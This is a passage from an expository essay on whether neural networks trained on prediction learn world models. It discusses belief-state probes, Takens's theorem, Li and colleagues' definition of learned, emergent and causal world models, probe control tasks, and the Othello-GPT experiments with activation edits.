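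A transformer can solve the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read; Shai and colleagues mention one that was built by hand. The 2001 result also doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because they can access earlier tokens instead of relying on a single running summary. The finding is therefore about what training tends to produce. The experiments were also very small, and the researchers did not edit the activations to check whether the networks used the beliefs.

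Researchers later made such edits. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on records of two simulated agents responding to each other, and found that the networks stored the belief about each agent in a separate part of their activations. Storing the beliefs separately saves space. If one agent has 3 possible states and the other has 6, a joint belief takes 3 × 6 − 1 = 17 numbers, while two separate beliefs take 2 + 5 = 7. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, the network's prediction moved about 98 percent of the way to the correct prediction for the new combination. For some of the other processes they tried, predictions did not respond to such edits. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers have an inductive bias towards storing beliefs separately,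 even where this is less accurate than a joint representation.

All these networks had trained on the process they were predicting. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six existing language models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Each language model had to infer the process from the string itself. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit) at the best layer. Replacing one belief with another moved the predictions towards those of the new belief, but inserting an unrelated belief did not.

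The main model's predictions were less impressive, typically about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor given only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also concede that a probe might be detecting some other feature from which the beliefs happen to follow, and that they have not shown that the extra information influences predictions beyond the next letter.

There is much less evidence from ordinary text, where nobody can calculate the correct beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for similar shapes. Only one cluster of features had support from both prediction and activation edits for interpreting its shape as a belief. The paper leaves open whether such structures arise for hidden variables of language, such as a word's role in its sentence.

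### Reconstructing a hidden state from one sensor

The walker's record consists of letters, but many instruments produce continuous readings. In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved a related theorem about these. Suppose a hidden state has m components, stays within a bounded region and changes according to a smooth, reversible rule with no randomness. A sensor records a single number y that depends smoothly on the state. Now take a window of 2m + 1 readings at equal intervals τ:

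(y(t), y(t − τ), y(t − 2τ), …, y(t − 2mτ)).

Generically, each hidden state gives a different window of sensor readings, and the set of windows is a smoothly bent and stretched copy of the set of states. One sensor is therefore enough to reconstruct a state with many components, if we keep enough of its past readings.

The weight on the spring has two components to its state, position and velocity, so the theorem asks for five readings. In this case two are enough. With readings a tenth of a second apart and a rate of 2 radians per second,

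velocity = 2 × (0.9801 × current − previous) / 0.1987.

We can estimate the weight's velocity, which the sensor never measured, from the first two readings. The change from 10.00 to 9.80 gives about −4 centimetres per second, so the weight is moving back towards the centre.

"Generically" means that there are exceptions, but an arbitrarily small adjustment to the rule or the sensor would remove them. One exception is a sensor that records how far the weight is from the centre but not on which side, so that a swing and its mirror image always produce the same readings. Stiffness and mass are another exception if we count them as components of the state that never change, because the readings depend only on their ratio.

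The copy also has its own coordinates. Nothing in a window is labelled "velocity", and because the copy may be curved, a linear probe could fail to find a quantity that the window determines. A transformer that receives a window of readings has the system's hidden state in this form before any training. Takens's theorem therefore shows how much information the readings contain, and we still need experiments to find out whether a network extracts that information. The theorem assumes perfect readings, so noise makes the reconstruction less exact.

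### What this does to the sceptics' argument

These results depend on the first sceptical premise, that training scores a network only on records, because having to match the records exactly forces a predictor to keep the necessary distinctions. But they challenge the third step, which treats the state space of the data as an alternative to the state of the world. For the walker who starts at position 3, the predictive states correspond one to one to the positions on the line. A sceptic can truthfully say that a perfect network has learned only the state space of its data, but that would not show that the network had failed to learn the walker's position.

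The second premise, that different processes can leave the same records, still holds. Suppose the clerk who records the walk writes M for any move and S for a stay. Positions 1 and 5 now give the same probabilities for future records, and so do 2 and 4. A perfect predictor could estimate how far the walker is from the middle, but it would not need to represent left and right separately. In general, prediction can recover the states of a process only up to predictive equivalence, which means that it merges any states that can never be distinguished from the records.

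The same applies to the mechanism behind the states. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any given process, and they expect networks to learn a minimal one. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any pair of interacting data streams can be written as the behaviour of two agents responding to each other, whatever produced the streams. So a network's representation of two agents is not by itself evidence that two agents produced the data.

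The theorems also apply to perfect predictors, and a nearly perfect predictor can be very different from a perfect one. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that has no information about the board and always gives every column a probability of 1/7 proposes only legal moves on more than 99 percent of possible boards.

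Sutskever has become more guarded about what training achieves in practice. In a later interview with Patel, also titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he added that the models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and that when a model makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the training data contained too little about the subject.

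## The case for treating a world model as a testable relation

Theorems about perfect predictors don't show what any particular trained network contains. Li and colleagues wrote their definition so that experiments could find out. They had seen heated arguments about world models in which it was unclear what people disagreed about, and they wanted a standard that fits most uses of the term but that a network can fail.

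### The definition

A chosen layer divides a network into two parts. The first, f₁, turns the input X into the activations Z, and the second, f₂, turns Z into the output Y. Li and colleagues then add M, a simplified description of the world that may or may not be present in Z. For the robot vacuum cleaner, M could be the robot's position on a floor plan.

There are two ways to arrive at M. Somebody standing in the living room could look at the robot and mark its position on the plan, which amounts to a function φ from the world to M. A researcher with no view of the room could try to calculate the position from the activations, using a function g from Z to M, which is a probe. The network contains the world model M if both ways give the same answer for every state w of the world:

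φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Real networks are rarely exact, so in practice the two sides only have to agree to a good approximation.

The equation means little unless φ and g are both simple. If g could be any function, a researcher could pick one at random, define φ as whatever it measures, and find a world model in every network. A very complicated g could also perform the computation that the researcher credits to the network. Researchers therefore choose g in advance from a restricted class, usually the linear functions. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, because nobody has a formula for something like a living room. Li and colleagues suggest accepting descriptions in terms that a person can reasonably understand, and they admit that this class is vague.

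Their worked example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which reported a neuron that tracked the sentiment of Amazon reviews.

| Part | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|
| W, the world | Reviewers, including their feelings |
| α, the observation function | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X, the input | The text of a review |
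| Z, the activations | The values of the network's 4,096 units |
| Y, the output | A prediction of the next character |
| M, the world model | The reviewer's sentiment |
| φ, from W to M | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| g, from Z to M | Reading the value of one unit |

Radford and colleagues tested the neuron on film reviews. A cut-off on its value correctly classified 92.30 percent of them as positive or negative, and a classifier using all 4,096 units correctly classified 92.88 percent. Almost everything the network retained about sentiment was therefore in that one neuron's value. The best method at the time reached 94.09 percent.

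### When the model is already in the input or the output

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to the network's calculations. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as g could compute M directly from the input.

The walker on the line of five positions fails this test. The walk starts at position 3, so

position = 3 + number of Rs − number of Ls,

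which is a linear function of the record. If a linear probe can find the position in a network's activations, another linear probe can find it in the raw input. Takens's theorem supplies similar cases, in which a window of readings already contains the hidden state.

A lamp with a single push button passes the test. Suppose the lamp is off at first, and we record for each second whether somebody pressed the button. The lamp is on after an odd number of presses. A linear function has to give each press a fixed effect, but a press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. So no linear function of the record gives the lamp's state, and if a linear probe can read that state from a network's activations, the network has done some of the calculation.

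Whether a feature counts as learned can depend on how the input is encoded. On a large set of Yelp reviews, Radford and colleagues got 95.22 percent accuracy from their network's activations, while a linear classifier using only the most frequent phrases of up to five words got 95.64 percent. The sentiment neuron still counts as learned, because the network received one character at a time and no single character reveals a review's sentiment. If the researchers had supplied the same reviews as phrase counts and allowed linear functions, the sentiment would already have been in the input.

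The opposite problem arises when the output contains M. If engineers train a network to report sentiment, finding sentiment in its activations is no surprise. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function of the output gives M. (Other researchers use the word for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) For example, the output of a network that predicts the walker's legal moves shows whether the walker is at the left end, because L then has a probability of zero. But positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next moves, so a perfect output would be the same for all three. A representation that distinguishes them is emergent, although by the earlier test it is not learned.

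### Maps in the statistics of words

The most important case for language models involves word co-occurrence, meaning how often words appear near each other. Places in the same region share weather, languages and news, so writers tend to mention them near similar words. A table of co-occurrence counts can therefore contain a rough map, even if whoever compiled it knew no geography.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) works through an idealised version for the US states. It assigns each pair of states a co-occurrence value that falls with distance:

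value = 10 × exp(−distance / 20),

with distance measured roughly in degrees of latitude. Two states 10 degrees apart get a value of 6.07, and two states 20 degrees apart get 3.68. Anyone who had the whole table and knew the formula could work backwards to every distance and draw the map, apart from its orientation. The paper extracts a map-like pattern from the table by a standard matrix calculation, without training a network.

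Real text behaves somewhat like this. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2, a language model. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word vectors, which compress each word's co-occurrences into one fixed list of numbers. The probes predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2 did much better, at 0.88 to 0.91, but mostly because it got the country or century right. Within a country or century, none of the representations ordered the items well. Static vectors built for particular Wikipedia entries, instead of for the words in a name, closed most of the remaining gap.

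These results make a successful probe weaker evidence of a model that goes beyond word associations. Barenholtz's comparison doesn't include activation edits, so the results don't rule out that language models use such maps.

They also don't quite show that the maps fail the "learned" condition. That condition compares the activations with the network's input, which in this experiment was just the name of a place or person. Co-occurrence counts describe a whole training collection, and no single name contains them. A language model with a rough map in its activations has extracted that map from an enormous amount of text, even if counting words would have been enough to recover much of it. Li and colleagues say that if a network's input consisted of co-occurrence counts, a map in its activations might not be learned. They say of Gurnee and Tegmark's result only that more work would be needed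 to establish a learned world model.

### Checking the probe with random labels

Another weakness of probes is that they can learn a task by themselves. Activations consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so even a linear function of them can fit a surprising variety of labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking a probe against a control task. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because these tags follow no linguistic pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

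A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the larger probe could learn almost any labelling, its success on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 percent against 96.6, but the second had higher selectivity.

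*Refit the Probe* (2026) applied the idea to networks that track a changing state, including parity, which is the lamp problem. Probes trained on the correct labels reached at least 99.97 percent accuracy, while control probes, trained on labels shuffled between sequences, stayed at the guessing rate of 50 percent.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked selective by another test but still scored 74.48 percent on random tags. Each tag depends on the word, so activations that make the word easy to identify also make the tag easier to learn. This conflicts with the control task's assumption that the activations carry no information about those tags.

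Control tasks also cannot settle the question about maps. If researchers gave places random coordinates, no probe could predict them for new places, so Llama-2 and static word vectors would both pass. Li and colleagues suggest a control that bears more directly on the network, in which researchers replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a probe of the same kind still succeeds.

### Two meanings of "causal"

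A network can contain a learned and emergent world model without using it. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. In the sentiment example, this aspect is the tone of the generated text, which changed with the neuron's value when Radford and colleagues set it to 1 or −1. (Li and colleagues give the values as one and zero.) With the neuron at −1, every sampled review contained negative sentences, though some also contained positive ones.

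Observing the neuron and the output together would not have been enough, because an unused copy of M could match the output just as well on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the relation on edited activations that no ordinary input produces.

A stronger condition, causal completeness, requires M to determine the entire output. The sentiment neuron does not meet it, because many next characters are compatible with the same mood. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT, and they speculate that general-purpose systems have at most local world models, which work only for certain subjects.

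In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) describes experiments with a language model that follows instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. A linear probe recovered the exact state of about 75 percent of the beakers, compared with the 63 percent that would have come from assuming nothing ever changed. Andreas grants that simple rules about which words had appeared together could explain much, but not all, of the probe's success.

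"Causal" in this definition means that a representation affects the network's output, not that it describes causes in the world. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, use "causal world model" in the second sense, for a model of the mechanisms that govern an environment. Such a model can help predict the effects of interventions.

A network can satisfy either sense without the other. In Kantamneni and colleagues' networks, editing the represented rate of oscillation tended to change the predictions to match. The rate is therefore part of a causal world model in Li and colleagues' sense, but those networks had no information about mass. Another network might represent the mass accurately without using it to make predictions.

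### Other standards

Li and colleagues deliberately require little of a world model. On Andreas's scale, they ask for a map, which represents the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to future work. Andreas also counts a map as a model, but he treats being a model as a matter of degree that depends partly on how much work the user still has to do. He places language models somewhere between maps and orreries. To illustrate their limits, he describes an edit that made a language model treat Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, but did not change its representation of Google to match. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map, pasting it elsewhere and expecting the rest to stay consistent.

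Vafa and colleagues judge a network by its behaviour alone. Their standard doesn't require anyone to guess how the network stores its information, and it can expose incoherence that a probe of the network's internals would miss. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that their reconstructions of the New York map implied by one network included streets with impossible orientations. The inductive bias probe, a later test of behaviour, examines how a network extends a few new examples. But Li and colleagues' look-up table for noughts and crosses would also pass a test of its answers, which is why they insist on examining a network's internals.

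Some definitions also require a world model to include the effects of actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a Shanghai AI Laboratory team, requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, so a generator of realistic video may not qualify. Kori and Russo's definition also includes actions, along with a measure of how good the outcomes are. The sentiment neuron meets neither definition, because it contains no information about how the reviewer would have felt if the parcel had arrived a week earlier.

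These standards describe different achievements, and there is little point in arguing over which one defines a world model. A positive result by Li and colleagues' standard is evidence that a network represents a state and perhaps uses it. Claiming that the network could also predict the results of an intervention requires a further experiment.

### World models and understanding

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a correct world model falls short of human understanding. Their main example is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which somebody builds a computer out of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, the operator places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a certain row of dominoes falls. With 641, that row never falls. A model that tracked every domino could explain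 this only by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes had not fallen either, whereas a person would say that 641 is prime.

They make a similar point about mathematics, where a reader can verify every line of a proof without understanding why the proof takes that approach. Their last case is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Someone could picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

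These examples count against the view, held by some researchers, that a world model is sufficient for understanding. They do little to weaken the argument of Li and colleagues, who avoid the word "understands" because they think it leads to confusion. Gupta and Pruthi do not claim that machines cannot understand.

Gupta and Pruthi raise a more threatening objection in reply to one counterargument. A defender might add "641 is prime" to the list of states that the world model represents. They answer that if researchers can add any abstraction they like, no evidence could count against the theory, and the explanation becomes circular. This is a fair complaint about world models in general, but it has less force when g must be simple and the researchers fix M in advance, because they can then test whether a linear probe for primality works on numbers it was not trained on.

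### Who supplies the description of the world?

A sceptic could make the same complaint about the definition. The investigator decides what M is, so the "world" that a probe finds may be only the investigator's own description.

Even under this definition, the sceptic is right that a world model cannot distinguish two states of the world that leave the same record, because those states also produce the same activations. The "learned" condition is about how easily a function can read M, and a network can meet it without adding any information to its input.

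Within those limits, the investigator can reasonably choose the description, because deciding to look for the state of a lamp does not make a probe succeed on new records. All measurement begins with a decision about what to measure, and under this definition researchers must at least state theirs. But the choice limits what the results mean, since a failed probe shows only that the network lacks this description in this form. The network may have another that nobody has thought of.

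A successful test can also be ambiguous. A probe might read the weight's position and velocity from a network trained on the recordings from the spring. An investigator who believed the device was a pendulum would get the same numbers and could claim to have found a model of a pendulum. The test supports the claim that the network represents a position and a velocity, but the investigator supplies the idea that they belong to a spring.

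The more serious difficulty is that φ is supposed to start from the world but in practice often starts from the data. People label a review's sentiment by reading it, without asking its author. Suppose a seller pays someone to praise a kettle that the person dislikes. The labeller will mark the review as positive, and the neuron will presumably classify it the same way. The equation appears to hold, but the neuron matches the tone of the text. To show that it models the reviewer's feelings, researchers would need independent evidence of those feelings, including cases in which they differ from the text. Such cases cannot exist for a record of every move in a board game, because the moves determine the position.

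## Is the evidence from games circular?

Researchers know the exact position at every point in a game, so they can check a probe without relying on anyone's judgement, which they cannot do with reviews or photographs. Sceptics regard the known position as a flaw. They argue that if the moves determine the position, anyone who finds it inside a network trained on moves has only rediscovered the training data.

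### The charge

Most of the argument concerns Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs to that colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, in order, such as E3, D3, C4. Anyone who knows the rules can replay it and work out which colour is on every square.

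Critics who call the evidence circular argue that the moves and rules of a game completely determine the board, so the "world" that a probe finds in the network is the dataset's own structure under another name. On this view, a game transcript is unlike a thermometer reading, which measures something other than itself. Some critics conclude that the finding is empty. A more cautious conclusion is that it is real but provides no evidence about data that measure an outside world.

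The contrast with a thermometer is partly right. Suppose two people play on a physical board and one of them forgets to turn over a disc. The transcript stays the same until somebody makes a move that the correct board would not allow. A network that worked out the board from this transcript would get the board that the rules require, not the one in front of the players. In computer-generated games, the only board is the one the program keeps in memory. The program picks a legal move and writes down the square. The record omits the colours of the discs, but replaying the moves restores them, so the observation function loses no information.

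However, someone can know the rules of a game without knowing everything that follows from them. The rules of Othello also determine the result of perfect play, but Hiroki Takizawa needed an enormous computation to report, in *Othello is Solved*, that it is a draw. Moreover, a network trained on transcripts does not start with the rules.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from the earlier ones. Each of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc was a token; the other four are occupied from the start. They gave the network no information about the existence of a board or about which squares were neighbours.

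The researchers used a collection of about 140,000 championship games and another with 20 million training games that a computer had generated by choosing legal moves at random. They then gave each network the beginnings of games it had not seen and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. The network trained on random games proposed an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the one trained on championship games and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

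Memorised transcripts could not explain this, because the first ten moves alone can be played in more than 24 million legal ways, which is more than the number of training games. Li and colleagues also removed every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. A network trained without that quarter of the game tree still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent. They note that its training games may have included some of the same positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but did not include the test sequences.

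They then looked for the board in the activations, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, misclassifying 20.4 percent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 27 percent in an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent in an untrained network.

A nonlinear probe can do some calculating, so the probe may have worked out the board instead of the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this doubt. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed it by labelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly at the best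 layer, compared with 75.0 percent for black and white. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy, 99.5 percent, on 1,000 further games.

The change of labels matters so much because Black and White take turns, so a disc labelled "mine" is black when Black is about to move and white when White is about to move. A linear probe cannot convert one set of labels into the other, for the same reason that it cannot compute the state of the lamp with a push button.

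The episode also counts against the idea that the researchers could only find what they had put in. They used linear probes to look for black and white discs, the categories used in the rules, but the probes failed because the network had stored the board in a form they had not anticipated.

### Four moves by hand

The test for a "learned" world model is whether a function as simple as the probe could compute the board from the moves. If one could, the probe's success would mean little. A short opening is enough to show that no linear function of the moves can compute the board.

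The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays E3, which traps E4 against E5 and turns it black. White answers D3, which traps D4 against D5 and turns it white. The discs on E3, E4 and E5 are now black, and those on D3, D4 and D5 are white. Black can then play C2, which turns D3 black, or C6, which turns D5 black. White can reply to either move with F3 or F5, which makes four legal games.

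| Black's second move | White's second move | Disc that White turns over | Colour of E4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | F3 | E4 | White |
| C2 | F5 | E5 | Black |
| C6 | F3 | E3 | Black |
| C6 | F5 | E4 | White |

E4 lies between F3 and D5 on one diagonal and between F5 and D3 on the other, so whether White captures E4 depends on which white disc Black has just turned over.

A linear function gives each move a fixed number of points towards "E4 is white", whatever the other moves were. The first and last games in the table together contain the same moves as the middle two, so both pairs get the same total. But E4 is white in both games of one pair and black in both games of the other. A correct function would need a higher total for the pair where E4 is white, so no linear function can be correct for all four games. The labels "mine" and "yours" don't help, since Black is about to move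 in all four games.

A linear function can still get many squares right, and two experiments measure how many. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained their own Othello network and compared several probes with a rule that always guesses a square's most common state. A linear probe on the raw moves made 79 percent fewer errors than that rule, and a probe with a hidden layer made 81 percent fewer. A linear probe on the trained network's activations made 97.5 percent fewer. This is further evidence that the network does the calculation, since even the probe with a hidden layer could not do it when given the moves directly.

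In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) isolated the contribution of the flips by giving a classifier a summary of who had placed each disc and how long ago, without turning any discs over. The classifier got 81 percent of all squares right, but only 65 percent of the occupied ones. A linear probe on Othello-GPT that used the labels "mine" and "yours" got 99 percent of squares right. The older linear probe, which used "black" and "white", got 74 percent in his tests, less than the 80 percent his classifier got with the same labels. On its own, the older probe would have been no evidence that the network had computed any flips.

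The output does not reveal the board either. White has the same three legal replies, D3, F3 and F5, whether Black opens with E3 or F4. A network trained on random games should therefore give the same prediction after either opening. But the boards differ, and after White replies F3, Black can play G3 only if the opening was E3. A network that kept only the information needed to predict White's reply would have lost this difference.

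Training seems to encourage networks to retain a representation of the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, in which errors in predicting later moves could not influence how the network processed earlier ones. Probes detected a much weaker representation of the board in the myopic network. But that network also trained less stably and predicted less well, so the comparison is only suggestive.

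### Changing discs inside the network

Li and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT used the board they had found. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer because the network otherwise partly undid it. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the same altered boards.

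Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which left an average of 0.02 errors instead of 2.73.

The probes had learned only what was on each square, not which moves were legal. So when the edited network predicted the right moves for the altered board, the information about how discs affect legal moves must have come from the network.

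Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, such as boards with two separate groups of discs. The edits worked just as well, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Brodjian and colleagues searched exhaustively for games leading to their own edited boards and found that edits worked about equally well whether or not such a game existed. No collection of legal transcripts includes these unreachable boards in its state space, so it is hard to maintain that the network contains only the state space of its training data.

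### How the network works out the board

None of this shows that the network follows the rules in the form a person would state them. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined how the network updates the board and found many separate rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. Such a rule might mark certain discs as captured if a particular move has just been played and certain nearby squares are occupied. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contained a single compact procedure, but their best guess was that it did not.

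*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used decision trees to describe what individual neurons respond to. It summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. A shortcut may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions correctly in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the researchers suggest that the network uses several methods at once.

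The heuristics weaken the compression argument for world models, because that argument would lead us to expect a short general rule. Othello-GPT has about 25 million adjustable numbers, far too few to store the game tree but apparently enough for a large collection of local rules. A sceptic could fairly compare these rules to epicycles. But the network still uses them to keep track of the discs, and evidence that it does so untidily does not show that the finding is empty.

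### Othello without flips

If the finding were circular, probes and edits should give the same results for any game in which the moves and rules determine the board. We can check this with Brodjian and colleagues' experiment, which trained identical networks on four versions of Othello. In two of the versions, a player could place a disc next to any disc of the same colour without trapping anything, and in two, discs never turned over.

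The table gives two of their measures. A probe score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing each square's most common state, and 1 means it is perfect. The edit score compares the network's prediction after an edit with the correct predictions for the original and altered boards. It runs from −1, an exact match with the original, to +1, an exact match with the altered board. These edits used directions from a linear probe.

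| Version of the game | Linear probe on the raw moves | Linear probe on the activations | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Placement next to own colour, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Placement next to own colour, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The charge of circularity applies fully to the last version. With the usual placement rule and no flips, every game fills in the same chequerboard in a different order, so the square determines the colour of the disc. A linear probe could recover the whole board from the raw moves, and even from an untrained network. Finding the board in a trained network would therefore be no evidence of what the network had learned. The edits also failed, presumably because the game records contained no examples of what happens when a square holds a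 disc of the other colour.

Standard Othello gave the opposite result on each of these points. The moves and the rules determine the board in both games, so that fact alone cannot explain the evidence from Othello-GPT. The strongest charge, that the finding is empty, is therefore wrong about standard Othello but right about the version that produces a chequerboard.

The third row is harder to interpret. In that game the colours do affect which moves are legal, and the network predicted well, but the edits failed. Brodjian and colleagues scored +0.86 with another method, which calculated a complete set of activations from the desired board, but only when they fitted it to a single point in the game. So an edit can fail because the researchers have not found the right way to make the change. Each main result also came from a single network, although retraining gave similar scores where edits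 succeeded.

### Games between experts

Random games are unusually informative about the rules because every legal move has some chance of occurring. With enough games, a move that never follows a given history is almost certainly illegal. Expert games can fit more than one set of rules, and a network's loss depends little on which set it learns, since terrible moves and illegal moves both have a frequency close to zero.

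It is tempting to blame this for the higher error rate of the network trained on championship games, 5.17 percent against 0.01. But the championship collection was also more than a hundred times smaller. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, separated the two factors by training seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on different amounts of each kind of game. The figures here are for versions that had no earlier training on text:

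| Training games | Illegal moves, championship games | Illegal moves, random games |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.8 to 17.7 percent | 23.7 to 37.8 percent |
| Full collection | 3.6 to 5.7 percent | Below 0.1 percent |

With equal numbers of games, the networks trained on championship games made fewer illegal moves, so the gap in the original experiment seems to be due to the size of the collection. However, Yuan and Søgaard tested each network on the kind of game it had trained on, and a network can avoid illegal moves in expert games by choosing popular moves.

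Their second test suggests that the networks trained on championship games had learned the rules less well than the first test indicated. When a network had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 21.9 to 28.1 percent after training on all the championship games, compared with 2.8 to 5.5 percent after training on random games. GPT-2's error rate rose from 5.6 percent for one move to 28.1 percent for two, whereas two independent chances of a 5.6 percent error would give only about 11 percent. Vafa and colleagues, who judged both kinds of network by their behaviour, also found the one trained on random games far more coherent.

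Yuan and Søgaard also compared networks with each other, which is less convincing evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, though they present it as stronger. They looked for a simple mapping from one network's activations to another's, and after applying it they found similarities of 69 to 97 percent. Because they didn't compare the networks with the board, the similarity could come from something simpler that all the networks represent, such as which squares players have used. The networks in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage those trained on random games still proposed illegal moves at least 23.7 percent of the time.

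Unlike random moves, however, the moves in championship games depend on the players' plans and abilities. Li and colleagues found signs of this when they changed squares one at a time to see which affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, nearly all the important squares were the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they would to a player thinking about strategy. The best probe for reading the board from this network got 9.4 percent of squares wrong.

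The causes of expert play are the closest thing in a game to an outside world that the record only partly reveals. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained networks to predict the next character in transcripts of real chess games. As in Othello, linear probes could read the position from the networks' activations, and editing this representation changed the predicted moves to match. He also found a representation of the players' skill, which is one such cause. Adding a "skill" direction to the activations raised one network's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

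No rule of chess determines a player's skill from the moves of one game, so the charge of circularity does not apply to this result in the same way. But the skill direction has the same ambiguity as the neuron that tracked the tone of reviews. It may represent the player's ability or only the quality of the moves so far, and the two usually go together. Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, gives an example where they differ. Li imagines a crow that learns to call out legal Othello moves by listening through a window, but might not know that a player once made bad moves on purpose to cheer up a friend. To show that a network represents skill itself, researchers would need games like this, in which a good player deliberately plays badly.

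The rules can also be a hidden cause. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games with different rules, so a network had to infer from the moves which game it was predicting. The moves alone do not determine the board, because the same list of moves can lead to different boards under different rules. Linear probes could still read the board for each type of game, and predictions were only about 0.5 percent worse than those of networks trained on a single type.

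### Beyond complete records

Those who make the cautious form of the charge accept that Othello-GPT represents the board, but they go too far in denying that this has any bearing on data that measure an outside world. Some sceptics claim that training on next tokens can produce only a list of surface correlations, whatever the data are. Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample, and one is enough to refute such a general claim.

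But the evidence from Othello doesn't show that networks trained on measurements also recover the state of the world. Othello transcripts contain no noise, and under known rules each one leads to exactly one board. The random games also include the consequences of every kind of move, so a network can learn what would happen if a player moved elsewhere. It still has no evidence about what would happen if the players stopped turning discs over, just as the spring recordings contained no evidence about what would happen if the mass were doubled.

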